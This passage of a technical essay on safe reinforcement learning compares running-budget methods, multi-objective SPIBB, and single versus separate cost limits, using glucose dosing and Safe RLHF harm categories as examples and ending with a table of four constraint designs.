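Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give the policy a running budget. Their method, BCRL, first learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action, Q*(s, a), and from each state, V*(s). It allows an action only if Q* is within the remaining budget δ, then updates the budget:

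$$\delta'=V^{*}(s')+\frac{\delta-Q^{*}(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

The budget for the next state is the lowest cost achievable from that state plus any spare budget. A patient who gets worse by chance therefore has a larger budget, which is legitimate because the limit applies to the average. If the cost predictions are exact and the original limit is achievable, every policy that follows this rule stays within that limit.

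Brahmanage and Kumar state that the method extends to several costs by tracking a vector of budgets. Their results on the 38 DSRL tasks don't test this, because each task has a single cost. An extension that checked each harm separately would lose the guarantee. For the patients with 12 hours out of range, the lowest achievable number of low-glucose hours is zero, as is the lowest achievable number of high-glucose hours, but no policy achieves both. With a budget of 5 for each, every check would pass for ten hours, and then no dose would be permitted. Keeping the guarantee requires knowing which combinations of costs are achievable, which is much harder to learn from a log.

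Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, take the limits from the behaviour policy. With high probability, the new policy must do at least as well as the behaviour policy on every objective separately. The behaviour policy itself always meets this requirement, so the problem always has a solution. They tested the method on a grid world and on hospital records of sepsis treatment. However, if physicians already cause too many low-glucose hours, this rule only prevents the new policy from causing more.

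### The case for one cost

Separate budgets require a separate label for each harm, and these labels are often expensive or missing. A log may record only that a safety driver took over or a nurse stopped the pump, which shows that something went wrong but not which harm occurred or was about to occur. The data then supports only a single cost unless someone reviews each intervention and assigns it to a category, and reviewers may disagree.

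Splitting the data also makes every estimate noisier. If 100 stays in a log contain some harm, the relative error in the overall rate is about 10%. If those stays are spread evenly over fourteen categories, each category has about seven, and the relative error in each rate is about 37%. A critic for a harm that never appears in the log will learn to predict zero, so its multiplier will fall to zero. A pooled critic may at least learn to predict harm in situations that are dangerous in general.

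Each additional limit makes it more likely that at least one is violated. Suppose training uses up every budget according to its own estimates, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others. The probability that all the limits hold is then 1/2 for one harm, 1/32 for five, and about 1 in 16,000 for fourteen. Upper confidence bounds help, but to be 95% sure that fourteen bounds all hold, each needs a confidence level of about 99.6%. With normally distributed errors, the margin grows from 1.6 standard errors for one bound to 2.7 for each of fourteen, and wider margins reduce reward or leave no policy that passes.

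A single budget is also easier to govern, because a hospital board can debate it, publish it and compare it from year to year. With fourteen limits, the board has to justify each one, and someone can loosen one without attracting much attention. Separate limits are a nuisance when people would willingly trade one harm for the other, as they would with dangerous hours on weekdays and dangerous hours on weekends.

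### Four designs compared

The table assumes that the cost estimates are right and that training finds the best policy. All the limits apply to averages over episodes.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total harm stays within one budget | One cost signal and one multiplier | A single harm can use the whole budget |
| Weighted sum | The weighted total stays within budget; with weights 1/dᵢ and a budget of 1, so does every harm | Separate labels and an exchange rate between harms | Protective weights rule out many acceptable policies, and looser ones let one harm exceed its limit |
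| Separate limits | Every harm stays within its limit, if some policy allows it | Labels, a critic and a multiplier for each harm | Multipliers grow without bound when the limits are impossible together, and rare harms have poor estimates |
| Strict priority | The most important limit holds if it can, then the next | The same as separate limits, plus a ranking | It can accept any amount of a lower-ranked harm to bring a higher-ranked one just under its limit |

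A developer can also group harms that people would accept trading against each other, add up the harms within each group, and give each group its own limit. Among the fourteen harm categories in Safe RLHF, for example, offensive language and controversial topics could share a limit, while child abuse has its own. This would need a few critics and multipliers instead of fourteen of each.
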